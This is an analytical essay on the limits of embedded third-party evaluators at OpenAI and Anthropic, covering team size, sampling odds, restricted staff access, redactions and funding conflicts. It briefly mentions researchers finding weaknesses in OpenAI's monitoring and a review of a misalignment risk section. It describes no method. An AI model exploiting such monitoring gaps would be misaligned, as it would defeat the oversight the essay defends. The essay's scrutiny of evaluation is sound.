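Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the size of METR's team in comments published by Global Security Mag: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with the same access as employees will also face the same large volume of documents. John Strand, who runs the security company Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight that people had asked for.

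Krell is right about what a small team can rule out. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, of which 10 reveal a serious fault. If the team reads 50 records at random, it has about a 60% chance of missing all 10. If it reads 300, that chance falls to about 3%. Real evaluators don't choose at random, and a good tip from an employee could lead them to the right record. Even so, a small team that finds no fault may have missed the records that reveal one, though any serious fault it does find is important evidence.

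AI can help people read more, but it also makes errors. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' work often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this criticism comes from the researchers themselves.

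Two people found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. A small team is suited to a narrow question like this, or to checking a simple fact such as the day a training run began, but it can't vouch for a whole company.

### Who decides what evaluators see and publish

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's November agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack", she added, referring to the messaging system where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

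Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

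Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

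In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. Apollo can do useful work on its four claims with the training records it will receive. But OpenAI helped choose the questions and approves the people who may answer them, so the assessors are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

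Even when testers get generous access, the public may not learn much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

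This is a hard case for Cotra's proposal because she wants companies to learn safety methods from one another's published evidence, but evidence on what speeds up AI research would also help them speed it up. Commercial interest and public safety are both reasons to withhold such evidence, so outsiders can't tell which one led Anthropic to remove a given passage. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say whether the omissions were reasonable, much as the experts advising Newsom suggest.

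Formal rights alone are a poor guide to how open a review will be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. McCandlish says the November assessment was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work either.

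The evaluators also depend on the companies financially. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluations, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 20 times the annual budget of the US government's own testing centre. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

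METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access and usage credits. Money is therefore less of a problem for METR than needing to be invited back, which Rif Saurous described in California as "soft pressure". Goodfire has a different conflict, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI should not count that work as an independent check.

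None of these ties proves that an evaluator has softened a finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. But the public has little protection if an evaluator less willing to disagree takes METR's place. A law could give evaluators a right to return, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and let them say publicly which questions a company prevented them from answering. Apollo already has a version of the last right, since it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.
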